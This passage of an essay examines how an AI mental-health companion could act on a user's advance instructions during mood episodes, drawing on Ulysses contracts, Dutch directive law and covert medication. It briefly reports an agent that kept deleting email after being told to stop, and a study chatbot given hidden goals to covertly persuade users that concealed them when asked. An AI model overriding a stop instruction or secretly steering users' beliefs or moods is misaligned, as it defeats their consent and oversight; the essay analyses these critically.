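| Weeks in a spell | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Other weeks | 285 | 1,615 | 1,900 |
| Total | 370 | 1,630 | 2,000 |

It goes off in 85 percent of the 100 weeks in a spell, which gives 85 correct alarms, and in 15 percent of the 1,900 other weeks, which gives 285 false ones. So 85 of the 370 alarms are correct, or about 23 percent. In a typical year Ana would get nine or ten alarms, and about two would be correct.

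If 5 percent of weeks again fall in a spell, the Fitbit study's figures for mania imply that about 30 percent of alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right while still catching 85 percent of the weeks in a spell, specificity would have to exceed 95 percent. For nine in ten to be right, it would have to reach about 99.5 percent.

Requiring two signs reduces false alarms. If two detectors were each as good as the one in the table and made their errors independently, about 63 percent of their joint alarms would be right, but they would miss 28 percent of the weeks in a spell. Their errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a new baby, a night flight or falling in love disturbs both sleep and typing.

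A companion that acted on every alarm without asking would therefore be wrong about three times in four. During a false alarm, Ana might be in high spirits because she has a new job, and the companion would dampen her justified joy because of a bad night's sleep. Other false alarms would come from grief or flu. Automatic messages to her sister would work no better, because her sister would probably stop reading them after seven false warnings in a year.

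After an alarm, the chance of a spell is still 23 percent, up from 5 percent, so the companion has good reason to ask Ana about it, as it would in a suspected emergency. It can tell her what it noticed and ask how she has been sleeping.

Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare*, reach a compatible conclusion from interviews with 102 people, including adolescent patients, their caregivers, clinicians, developers and ethicists. Participants warned that a system that ignores context and what an experience means to the patient will misclassify people and damage relationships. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues propose that patient and clinician agree in advance on a "personalized roadmap" that sets out what the system monitors, what threshold justifies action and what happens when the algorithm and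 the patient disagree. A company's settings page is likely to leave out how disagreements are handled, which is the part Ana needs most.

### When people choose to be asked

There is evidence that people overuse the rule "ask me first" and that it protects them less than they expect, even though it is the obvious rule for Ana to write if alarms are so often wrong.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied permissions for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as sending email or booking travel. 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest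 to the user. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

Participants who wrote standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 133 of 199, or 67 percent. Participants who decided on every action approved 40 percent of such requests. As a result, the group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

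It is not clear why the rule-writers were so permissive. Perhaps they felt that writing the rules had already made them safe. The comparison is also uneven, because they saw prompts only for actions they had chosen to be asked about. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later without random assignment, although excluding them gave a similar result. A mix of acceptable and unacceptable actions doesn't fully explain why people chose "ask". Every private-information action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing acceptable there, yet 23 of 35 chose "ask". Like Ana, they had no way to know in advance which actions would be overreach.

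Yan concludes that "ask" postpones the decision, so it is not a neutral compromise. Postponing is worse for Ana than for someone booking a flight, because her judgement changes with the emotional state her instructions cover. During an elated spell, she would very likely refuse help calming down and accept an offer of a premium plan. She should keep "ask" for cases where her answer at the time will be worth having, and use "never" for things she is sure she would regret.

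A written rule also has to work. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting her email anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Yan's own prototype used a language model to sort software tools into categories so that rules could apply to them. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that a rule should have blocked. A companion would presumably make more mistakes, because "don't spoil a good mood" is a much less clear instruction than "don't delete anything". Where possible, the company should enforce Ana's prohibitions in ordinary software, for example by giving the program no way to message anyone outside her list of contacts, however the model interprets her words.

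### Ana's instructions

Ana writes her instructions on a quiet afternoon, with her sister and, if possible, her doctor or someone who has had similar spells. They start from what happened last time.

| Subject | What Ana writes |
|---|---|
| Panic attacks | "If I type 'it's happening again', slow your voice and take me through the breathing. Keep checking whether it helps. Stop when I say stop." |
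| Signs of an elated spell | "I'm up past three two nights running and I'm not tired. I have a business idea and it can't wait. I say my sister is holding me back. One of these is just me. Two in a week means ask." |
| What you may do then | "Tell me which signs you saw. Show me this page. Ask how I've slept. Suggest I leave anything over £100 until tomorrow." |
| What you may never do | "Don't try to bring my mood down without telling me. Don't tell me anything untrue. Don't sell me anything. Don't treat missing Dad as a symptom." |
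| Whom to contact | "My sister, then my doctor. Ask me first and show me the message." |
| Expiry | "This runs out in six months. I can renew it only in a week when you've seen none of the signs." |
| Log | "Every time you use this page, write down what you saw, what you did and what I said. I can read it and add to it." |

The panic instruction is close to a standing "allow", because Ana starts the exercise herself and can stop it at once. She describes the signs of a spell in her own words because "elevated mood" could describe any good week, whereas she recognises the remark about her sister from last time. She requires two signs, accepting that the companion will miss some spells in exchange for fewer false alarms. The signs should come from what she tells the companion or agrees to share, so it should not read her bank statements if she doesn't want it to.

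A companion with a memory as short as PAIR's could lose Ana's page of instructions within days, so the company should store it as a separate document that the system reads every time and can't edit. Mouchabac and colleagues' idea of updating a directive automatically is too risky here, because a system that is allowed to rewrite its own permissions can drift far from what Ana agreed to. The system can suggest a change, and Ana can decide on an ordinary day.

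When the page expires, she has to review it, and she can use the log to do so. After six months she might find five alarms: one for the start of a spell, two for deadlines, one for a wedding and one she can't explain. She could then drop the sign that keeps causing false alarms. She could also check whether the companion did anything the page doesn't allow, but the company's own system writes the log, so it is weak evidence of that unless someone outside the company can audit it.

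These instructions work as long as Ana accepts the question when the companion asks it. In a real spell, she will probably say that she has never felt better and tell the companion to stop asking, which it then has to do under this page.

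## Asking to be overruled later

Ana's instructions so far let her end the companion's questions during an elated spell by telling it to stop. A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, would take that power away by asking others to override her later refusal. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release.

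Trials of ordinary psychiatric advance directives usually count a compulsory admission as a failure, but people who write self-binding directives are requesting one, often early in an episode. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode, people took his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. When he is well he can list his early signs, which his family also notices. They include fast speech, "bible-bashing" and talking about philosophical questions. He wants clinicians to admit him at that stage, even though he resists treatment then. But he still seems to be in control, so they usually judge that he falls below the threshold for compulsory care.

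P's doctors might then be overriding a man who can still decide for himself. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) calls a directive capacity-sensitive if it overrides only refusals a person makes without decision-making capacity. A capacity-insensitive directive also overrides refusals the person makes with capacity. Many writers don't say which kind they mean, although some of the strongest objections apply only to the capacity-insensitive kind.

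### The Dutch law

The Netherlands has had rules for self-binding directives since 2008, when it added them to the *Wet Bopz*, its law on compulsory psychiatric admission. Anyone aged 16 or over who was able to decide about treatment could commit herself to it in advance, even if her illness did not make her dangerous. She and a hospital psychiatrist wrote down the circumstances that would justify admission, the treatment she wanted and its length, up to six weeks. A psychiatrist who was not treating her then had to examine her and confirm that she understood what she was signing. The directive lasted a year and was renewable. She could withdraw it sooner only if the psychiatrist who wrote it with her agreed or an uninvolved psychiatrist confirmed that she understood what she was doing.

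If those circumstances arose and she refused admission, her psychiatrist or a person she had named could ask the public prosecutor to go to court. An uninvolved psychiatrist had to confirm that the circumstances had arisen, and the court had five days to decide. Without her consent, the hospital could give her only the treatment in the directive. It had to discharge her as soon as she could assess her own interests again. An inspector then checked whether the treatment had matched the directive. She could also complain if the hospital failed to give her the treatment.

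Gergel and Owen point out that the court didn't have to find that she had lost capacity. The discharge rule partly made up for this, since the hospital could not keep a patient who could assess her own interests.

The Dutch Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act took effect on 1 January 2020. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that an independent physician must assess a person's capacity when she writes a self-binding directive. The directive must state when involuntary treatment should start, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. The Act also ties compulsory care to serious harm. According to Dwang in de zorg's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?*, the care must be proportionate, effective and the only way to remove that harm.

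Few people have used either version. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 professionals, a policy expert and seven patients with directives, whom they had great difficulty finding. Many professionals don't know that the directives exist. Court authorisation, one of the safeguards, can take more than four weeks, while a person can fall seriously ill within days. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, but the authorisation did not arrive in time. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) argued that too many detailed rules threaten the empowerment that the directives are supposed to bring.

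Van Melle and colleagues would let the psychiatrist and a trusted person apply together, and a judge would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. The Dutch government's draft bill, *Wijziging van de Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, would instead allow temporary compulsory care once the prosecutor has applied to the court, before the judge has ruled. This would help someone like P, but a patient whose doctors had misjudged her would already be being treated when the judge heard her case.

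Some people with directives never needed to be treated by force. In a crisis, staff could show them what they had written and persuade them to accept treatment. "The mere fact that they had a self-binding directive was enough," the policy expert said. Nearly everyone interviewed had written a directive or helped with one, so their generally favourable views are unsurprising, but this observation is useful for a system that can only talk.

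### What people with bipolar disorder say

In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a survey on advance planning to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77 percent) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13 percent were undecided and 10 percent were against. Gergel, Das and colleagues analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021). Of these 565 people, 463 (82 percent) were in favour, and 411 of those supporters (89 percent) said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Support was higher in this group partly because undecided people seldom explained their answers.

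The response rate was only 5.61 percent, counting carers, and people who answer a survey about planning for a crisis probably like planning more than most. The question was also mildly worded. Respondents read that some people think such a statement is a good idea, then answered whether a care plan should stand even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode. The question did not mention force, so some may have imagined a nurse following their plan rather than police coming to their door. Still, 69 percent wanted a self-binding clause in their own directive. Past detention was somewhat more common among supporters than among opponents (36 percent versus 25 percent), so experience of force does not seem to have turned people against the idea.

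About half of the 65 people who rejected self-binding had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date before anyone used it. One feared being committed forever to a plan that a controlling family might exploit. Twenty-six said their thinking when unwell can still be valid, and 26 objected that overriding it would violate their rights or dignity. One of them wrote that even when mad, "I'm still a human and have the right to make decisions". Another enjoyed being manic, got a lot done while manic, and did far more damage when depressed. The majority's view is no reason to bind this person, who can decline to write a directive.

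*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) reports similar support in Germany, where the law has no specific provision for self-binding. One person with bipolar disorder wished that colleagues had succeeded in arranging a committal during an earlier episode, because the guilt afterwards was so hard to bear. Another expected to mind compulsory treatment less after choosing it: "I wanted to be tied up, so to speak." But patients and relatives were more comfortable with early admission than with early forced medication. They apparently found it easier to let others limit what a patient could do than change the patient's state of mind.

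### Jessica's case

*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) is the first published case report of somebody using a self-binding directive. "Jessica" is a single mother in her fifties who has had bipolar disorder for several decades. She was about to start a new job and didn't want to lose it to another manic episode. Because the law in England and Wales does not provide for self-binding, her document could only request an assessment under the Mental Health Act, in which two doctors and usually a specialist social worker decide whether to detain someone. It also described, in her own words, how she behaves when she can no longer make decisions about treatment.

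During the drafting, staff noticed that Jessica was depressed. She still had capacity but found it hard to imagine recovering, so they postponed the meeting until she felt better. She finished the document in August 2021.

When she began to relapse, she supported the plan at first. As the mania grew she rejected it, saying that she had written it while depressed and that her present wishes should count. Her objection was plausible and partly true, but the document contained her own note that the depression was lifting and a consultant psychiatrist's assessment that she had capacity. The assessment team detained her. Almost a year later, after she had recovered, she said that professionals should follow what she wrote when well and override her if necessary. She kept the self-binding part of the document, but she had found the assessment frightening and asked that in future the police come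 only if they are needed.

At least 13 health professionals dealt with Jessica on her way to hospital. Only two used the document to plan her treatment, although her records carried an alert requiring staff to read it. Both were psychiatrists from a team linked to the research project. An AI companion could do better, since a company can make it read Ana's page before every conversation.

The case shows that self-binding can work roughly as its supporters hope, but the document may not have changed what happened. Doctors could have detained Jessica without it, and had detained her once before. The researchers also chose her from their own project, partly because she was keen to tell her story.

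Jessica's later approval fits the "thank you" theory in psychiatry, which dates from 1975 and holds that coercion is justified if a person who needs treatment loses capacity, regains it, and then approves of the coercion. But a doctor deciding whether to coerce a patient doesn't know whether the patient will later approve. Retrospective approval is fairly common among detained patients, but it appears to vary between countries and circumstances. Stephenson and colleagues argue that the theory lacked a request made beforehand, which Jessica's case includes.

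Gratitude is weaker evidence when the intervention itself may have produced it. Psychiatric treatment that restores a patient's capacity leaves her better able to judge the treatment. But a user may come to approve of an AI companion without regaining any capacity, since talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one again. If the companion had calmed Ana against her will and she thanked it afterwards, she should also check whether it had helped by looking at her bank statements and asking her sister how the month had gone.

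### Who has authority over the later refusal

The 2023 review by Stephenson and colleagues covers 50 academic articles. The most common argument for self-binding directives is that they promote autonomy (38 articles), and the most common argument against them is that they diminish it (26). The review suggests that the two sides mean different things by autonomy. It can mean living by one's long-term plans and considered values, or negative liberty, the ability to do what one wants at the moment without interference. Overriding Ana during a spell would serve her plans but reduce her liberty. On this account, anyone considering writing a directive has to decide which they value more.

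That settles what Ana wants in the afternoon when she writes her page, but not why her afternoon preference should override her objection that night. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to explain this with precedent autonomy, the idea that the preferences a person has while autonomous take priority over those she has after losing autonomy. One of his examples, which Gergel and Owen recount, is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood in advance and later pleads for a transfusion while deranged. Dworkin holds that doctors must follow the earlier refusal. Most people will find this much harder to accept than the story of Ulysses, although an earlier decision overrides a later plea in both. The Ulysses story seems to persuade people partly because the ropes save his life.

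The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser raised objections in the early 1980s. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, cite her for the point that earlier consent cannot easily bind someone who later resists, and that many legal systems give little basis for putting past wishes above present ones. Fifteen articles in the review raise the same problem. Some draw on philosophers who doubt that a person persists through great psychological change, which would mean that whoever wrote the directive is binding someone else.

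A capacity-sensitive directive avoids much of this dispute because it depends on whether Ana can make the decision now, not on which Ana is the real one. If she can, her refusal stands, even if it contradicts everything she wrote. Otherwise someone has to decide for her, and her own instructions are a better guide than a stranger's guess. John Stuart Mill's view that a contract to become a slave is void, which some critics invoke, doesn't apply here, because Ana keeps her freedom to decide and is only arranging what should happen when she is unable to.

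People with severe mania usually lack the capacity to decide about treatment. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97 percent of patients admitted with mania had impaired capacity. But P wants help before he reaches that point, and a capacity-sensitive directive cannot guarantee it. Gergel and Owen propose that he describe his own signs of losing capacity, so that assessors recognise it sooner. This would help with someone who reasons fluently but no longer believes that the warnings apply to him. It would not justify overriding him when he shows the signs but can still decide, and his directive would then serve only as a reminder of what he wanted.

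The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities objects more radically, rejecting assessments of mental capacity and calling for an end to involuntary treatment, while supporting everyone's right to plan ahead. Gergel and colleagues reply that many people with bipolar disorder describe losing capacity themselves and want others to act on it, and that human rights advocates should take their views into account. This is a good reply for people who freely choose to bind themselves, but it is less help to someone who signs because her family or doctor expects it. Scholten and colleagues report that patients, relatives and professionals rarely share the philosophers' worries about identity but do worry about undue influence, which is a reason to involve a neutral helper.

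Lundahl and colleagues argue that self-binding is a mistake for some patients who ask for it. People with borderline personality disorder often have rapid changes of emotion and strong self-destructive impulses. In Stockholm, some arrive at emergency units and say they will be safe only if doctors admit them compulsorily. But these patients usually keep their capacity to make decisions in a crisis, and the benefit of compulsory care is uncertain. It may do harm, because a person who hands over control gets less practice at coping. Lundahl and colleagues conclude that a prior request cannot justify compulsory care when either incapacity or benefit is in doubt. They accept that self-binding may be justified in mania, and leave open whether it is justified for other diagnoses.

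Their argument applies to Ana's panic attacks. She can still decide during an attack whether to continue a breathing exercise, so she should not bind the companion in advance to continue after she says "stop". Her elated spells are the only serious candidate for a request to be overruled later.

### When Ana says "stop"

Suppose Ana adds a line to her page: "If I'm in a spell and I tell you to stop, don't." Whether the companion should obey this line depends on what it is doing when she objects.

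She might have bound the companion not to chat between midnight and six, and not to flatter her or praise her business ideas during a spell. When she tells it to stop being difficult and talk to her, it still declines. She loses something she wants, but the companion isn't trying to change her mood, and nobody owes her praise in the middle of the night. A friend who had promised not to lend her money during a spell could likewise refuse without wronging her. If a detector wrongly flagged a spell, she would lose an evening's conversation. She could even keep the night limit all year, so that it didn't depend on a detector.

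The limit needs exceptions. If she types "it's happening again", the companion should still lead her through the breathing, and it should always respond to an emergency. If she uses the phrase to get around the limit, she will get only a breathing exercise.

Ana also needs a way to cancel the limits. She might let herself do so at any time, with the change taking effect three days later. Nobody would have to judge whether she was ill, and if she was well she would wait only three days. Since a spell of illness can last much longer than that, she could choose to require her sister's agreement as well, much as Dutch patients needed a psychiatrist's agreement to withdraw a directive.

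Alternatively, she might have bound the companion to keep working on her mood even after she tells it to stop. It would slow its voice, steer her away from exciting subjects and keep suggesting that the business idea can wait. But the companion cannot assess her capacity, and most of its alarms are false, so it would usually be dampening the good mood of a healthy woman who had told it to leave her alone. The benefit is also doubtful, because the chatbot trials measured depression and anxiety, not elation, and people rated AI support less highly when they had not chosen it.

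Her advance request therefore gives the system good authority to keep the limits in place after she says "stop", but not to keep calming her. Any attempt to change her mood should end at that point. The German interviewees were more uneasy about forced medication than about admission, which reflects a similar difference.

The Dutch experience suggests a small addition, which is that Ana could authorise the companion to show her own page to her once a day while her signs continue, even if she has told it to stop asking. This overrides her, but she can dismiss the page in a second, and she can dispute her own reasons while it is open.

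Ana's sister could have a role as well. A woman in the Dutch interviews said her sister had phoned staff to warn that things were going badly. Staff replied that they had seen the woman the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. Ana could let her own sister switch on the limits for a fortnight, without the companion reporting anything to her sister. A sister can also be controlling, as the survey respondent feared their family would be, so this power should only restrict the companion and should expire automatically. It would be more serious for the companion to message Ana's sister after Ana had refused, because Ana can't take the disclosure back.

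### Without a doctor or a court

The Dutch rules of 2008 show how much a hospital patient had around her that Ana lacks.

| Safeguard in the *Wet Bopz* | What Ana has |
|---|---|
| An uninvolved psychiatrist confirms that she understands the directive | Nobody, unless she asks her own doctor |
| An uninvolved psychiatrist confirms that the agreed circumstances have arisen | The company's detector |
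| A court authorises the override | Nobody |
| The hospital discharges her once she can assess her own interests | A system that cannot assess this |
| An inspector checks whether the treatment matched the directive | A log written by the company's own system |

She can fill some of these gaps. She could ask her doctor to confirm her capacity when she writes the page, and she could set a fixed end date so that nobody has to judge whether she has recovered. She could also let her sister or doctor read the log afterwards.

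Independent review is much harder to provide at the moment of the override. Dutch courts have struggled to rule quickly enough for an illness that develops over days, while an AI companion decides how to answer within seconds. The company also has a conflict of interest, since it may earn more when Ana talks for longer. A night limit doesn't need a judge's approval, because Ana sets it in advance and it works the same way whatever the company thinks of her mood. But a decision to keep calming her after she has refused does need independent review, and at present there is nobody to carry it out.

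Ana can also close the app, whereas a patient cannot leave a locked ward. A mistaken override by a companion is therefore far less serious than a mistaken detention, and Ana does not face a crowd of professionals coming into her home, which Jessica found frightening. But the companion cannot hold Ana to the limits. If it won't discuss her business idea at 3 a.m., she can open another chatbot that will. The limits may still delay her for a night, especially if this is the companion she usually turns to. The company should not strengthen them by making the app harder to leave, because that would confine her without any of the safeguards that Dutch patients had.

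Ana's ability to leave also undermines any promise to keep calming her. If she notices the slower voice during a spell and dislikes it, she will leave. To continue anyway, the companion would have to keep her from noticing.

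## Acting on feelings without telling the user

If Ana has told the companion to leave her mood alone, secretly changing it would add deceit to an influence she has refused. At other times, she may want some secrecy and tell it, "Cheer me up when I'm low, but don't announce it." This request makes sense because a joke tends to fall flat if it is announced as an attempt to help, and her sister has cheered her up unannounced for years. But Ana can't object to something she doesn't notice, so she has to set the limits when she gives permission.

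### Three things a system can hide

The companion could hide that it has read her mood, that it is trying to change her mood, or how it is doing so.

| What it hides | Example | What Ana can't do |
|---|---|---|
| That it has read her mood | It infers from her slow typing that she is low, and stores the estimate | Correct the estimate |
| That it is trying to change her mood | She has said she is low. It asks about her last holiday to lift her spirits, and she takes this for curiosity | Decline |
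| How it is changing her mood | She has asked for calming, but doesn't know that its voice slows a little with each reply | Refuse that method and keep the rest |

An AI companion that secretly estimates a user's mood isn't covertly managing it until it acts on the estimate. The secret estimate still matters, because the company could use it for something else, such as choosing when to show the user an offer.

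A doctor who gives a deceptive placebo hides only the method. The patient knows that the doctor wants to relieve her pain, but not that the pill is inert. If the aim itself is hidden, a person doesn't know that there is anything to refuse. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot had a hidden aim. Under the heading "Private confidential goals", the researchers instructed it to "gently guide" conversations for or against universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In simulated conversations, one of the two models they used kept these instructions confidential even when the user asked.

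The companion shouldn't copy that. Ana said "don't announce it," so the companion may stay silent about trying to cheer her up, but it may not deny it if she asks.

### Hiding medicine in food

Covert medication means giving someone a drug without their knowledge, usually in food or drink. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* (Latha, 2010) discusses a mother who put antipsychotic medicine in the tea of her son, who had schizophrenia.

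Older surveys found that carers commonly hid drugs in patients' food and drink. *Concealment of drugs in food and beverages in nursing homes* (Kirkevold and Engedal, 2004) is based on carers' reports on 1,926 patients in Norway. Within one week, 11 percent of patients on regular units and 17 percent on dementia units had received hidden drugs, nearly always as a routine, although no Norwegian law allowed it. Patients' records mentioned it in only 40 percent of cases. Patients given hidden drugs were more likely than others to be on antipsychotics and other medicines that can sedate, and carers hid drugs less often where there were more staff per patient, so some carers were probably doing it to keep patients quiet. The paper also cites an earlier British survey in which 71 percent of residential, nursing and inpatient units hid drugs at least sometimes.

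These figures are more than twenty years old, and record-keeping may have improved. *Natural language processing application to identify covert administration of medicines*, a 2026 audit at a London mental health trust, looked at 43 patients who had received hidden medicine. Most also had a capacity assessment and a meeting about their best interests. But the audit found these patients by searching their records, so it would have missed anyone whose carers didn't record the hidden medicine.

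British guidance now strictly limits hiding medicines from patients. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Covert administration of medicines* allows it only when the patient lacks the capacity to decide about the medicine. Staff should first find out why the patient refuses it, since a smaller tablet might solve the problem. The prescriber and a team of professionals then decide, usually at a best interests meeting, whether the medicine is necessary and whether a less restrictive option exists. NICE's *Quality statement 6*, a national standard for care homes, requires a relative, independent advocate or someone else who can speak for the resident to attend the meeting. Staff record every hidden dose and review the plan regularly. If the patient regains capacity, the hidden doses must stop, even if the patient will then refuse a drug they need.

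*Covert Treatment in Psychiatry* (Singh, 2008) defends wider use of hidden medicine as a stopgap in psychosis. It can spare a patient restraint and forced injections, and shorten the time in which he might harm himself or others. It can also restore his ability to decide, after which doctors can ask for his consent. Singh compares a psychotic patient who lacks insight to an unconscious one, whom doctors treat without asking. The comparison is weak, because an unconscious patient isn't refusing anything. Also, a patient who denies that he is ill may still be able to decide about a particular drug, for instance because he remembers its side effects.

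Hidden treatment can also mislead the patient about his own health. If he recovers, he may conclude that he was never ill, and he won't learn that he relapses without the drug. Latha adds that he may take something else that interferes with the drug. Ana could be misled in a milder way. If the companion secretly lifted her mood most evenings, she might tell her doctor that her low spells pass on their own.

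Secret treatment can do further harm when patients discover it. At a nineteenth-century *Annual Meeting of the Association of Medical Officers of Asylums and Hospitals*, the president described patients who tasted the laxatives in their cakes and tea and concluded that someone was trying to poison them. Latha warns that patients who find out may refuse later treatment and distrust their families and doctors. Singh expects most patients to accept what happened if a trusted relative explains it, but he bases this on clinical experience.

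An English court case shows how secrecy can spread from a patient to her family and the public. A, a young woman who lacked the capacity to decide about her treatment, refused the hormones she needed to go through puberty. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Council and Official Solicitor fail in appeal over administration of covert medication*, a judge authorised hidden doses in September 2020 and ordered that A's mother not be told, in case she undermined the plan. Martin (2024), who followed the case as a public observer, describes how A refused the medicine every day and then received it in secret. A's mother learned of this only after about two years. Martin and her fellow observers, whom the court had also kept from knowing, had meanwhile published a misleading account in good faith.

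In March 2024, a new judge decided that the hidden doses should stop and that A should be told about them. The council and the Official Solicitor appealed and lost, as Lord Justice Jackson's judgment in *A (Covert Medication: Residence)* records. Martin (2024) reported in October that the new judge's order also left A to decide whether to keep taking the medicine, and allowed her to go home to her mother after five years in a care home.

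Under the medical rules, a companion may almost never act in secret on its own authority. Staff may never hide medicine from a patient who can decide whether to take it, and on a low evening Ana can nearly always decide whether she wants cheering up. In an elated spell she may be unable to decide, but the companion has no prescriber to consult, no meeting to review its plan and nobody to speak for her. Implied consent covers a sympathetic reply, but not a plan she doesn't know about. The companion needs her agreement beforehand if it is to work on her mood without telling her at the time.

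### Agreeing to be kept in the dark

Singh has written an advance directive asking to be treated covertly if he ever becomes psychotic, loses insight, refuses treatment and is a danger to himself or others. The covert treatment would last until he can understand his illness and consent. He would appoint a proxy to make the decision after consulting his psychiatrist and, if necessary, a second one.

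This is not contradictory, because Singh knows the circumstances, the purpose and who will decide. He gives up only knowing when it is happening. People do something similar when they tell friends they would love a surprise party.

However, his directive doesn't say when anyone should tell him what they did. Elsewhere in the article, Singh says he would tell patients about hidden drugs if they asked, but a patient who suspects nothing has no reason to ask.

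Research ethics has a more complete procedure. To separate a drug's effects from the effects of expecting it, researchers sometimes give participants a placebo and call it a drug, or the reverse. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) proposes "authorized deception" for such studies. The consent form tells participants that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent ethics committee has found the form accurate about the major risks and benefits, and that the researchers will explain the deception at the end. Anyone who objects can decline to take part. Miller and colleagues don't think an explanation afterwards is enough without the warning, because participants would already have been deceived without a chance to refuse.

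*Honesty in Human Subject Research* describes this as asking people to waive a right not to be deceived. Researchers must reveal enough in the request to respect that right, but not so much that they spoil the study. Asking may affect the results less than researchers fear. In one experiment that Miller and colleagues cite, 68 psychology students read transcripts of a rape trial and judged who was responsible. Half had first read that the researchers might purposely misinform them, and this made no difference to their judgements. But psychology students may expect deception anyway, so patients could react differently.

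People also disagree about how much deception they would accept. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* reports interviews in which hardly anyone thought deception was wrong in itself, but the interviewees disagreed about every form of it that the researchers described.

Miller and colleagues don't extend their proposal to ordinary treatment, where they think the same deception would be fraudulent. They object to a study in which women with irritable bowel syndrome received placebos described as proven drugs, partly because the women's regular doctor ran it. A companion is more like that doctor than like a stranger running an experiment, since Ana relies on it and there is no final debriefing in which it explains the deception. Her case is easier in another respect, because researchers deceive people for the benefit of science, whereas Ana wants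 the secrecy for her own benefit.

The companion can also do what Ana asks without lying to her. In an ordinary drug trial, participants know they will get either the drug or a placebo, but not which. Miller and colleagues class this as withholding information, which they distinguish from intentionally false communication. Ana could give permission on the same terms, knowing that some of the companion's jokes are meant to cheer her up but not which ones.

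### Whether hiding it helps

Placebos appear to work even without deceit. In trials of open-label placebos, people know that what they are taking has no active ingredient. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants and found an average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations over the control groups. The benefit was larger for patients with a diagnosed condition (0.47) than for other people (0.29). Several of the non-clinical trials dealt with feelings, including sadness and guilt that the researchers had induced.

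Openly labelled placebos showed a benefit in what people reported (0.39), but on objective measures, such as physiological tests, the effect was 0.09 and not statistically significant. This difference may matter less when the aim is to change a mood than when it is to heal a wound, but some people may have told the researchers what they wanted to hear. Researchers can't blind participants to an openly labelled placebo, and most of the comparisons were with people who received nothing. The trials were small, and half lasted a week or less.

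Newer results are mixed. *Open-label placebos reduce hair cortisol concentrations and psychological distress* (Liedtke, Schaefer and Enge, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 134 students facing oral exams to four weeks of open placebos or a control group. The placebo group were less distressed and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their hair. But *The effect of open-label placebo on anxiety, cortisol, and pain levels* reports a trial of 47 children in which drinking a placebo juice before a needle went into a vein did not reduce pain, anxiety or cortisol.

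Placebos may still work better when people are deceived about them. *Social pain*, a review of treatments for the hurt of rejection, includes one study of a deceptive placebo and one of an open placebo. A nasal spray that researchers passed off as a painkiller reduced distress about a recent break-up by 1.04 standard deviations compared with a control group. Open placebos reduced hurt feelings by 0.77 standard deviations among people who had been left out. Because the two studies dealt with different kinds of hurt, we can't use the difference between their results to measure how much deception adds.

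What researchers tell people about a placebo may matter more than whether they hide that it is one. In the trials that Fendel and colleagues combined, the average benefit was 0.38 when researchers said encouraging things, such as that placebo effects are powerful, and 0.11 when they didn't, although the difference could be due to chance. If the company has evidence that a slower voice helps people settle, the companion may do better to tell Ana so than to slow down without explanation, though jokes are probably an exception to this kind of openness.

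The experiment by Velez and colleagues also compared hidden with open influence, but it measured opinions rather than moods. The researchers gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to a custom-built assistant, then randomly divided them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it had been told to. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

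The eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively, and the smaller one was just detectable.

The hidden and open conversations differed in more than secrecy. Four in ten people in the hidden group never encountered the argument. When it did come up, the sentences about basic income typically came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. So the experiment shows that occasional asides persuade much less than a sustained argument, but not how much of the gap was due to hiding the aim.

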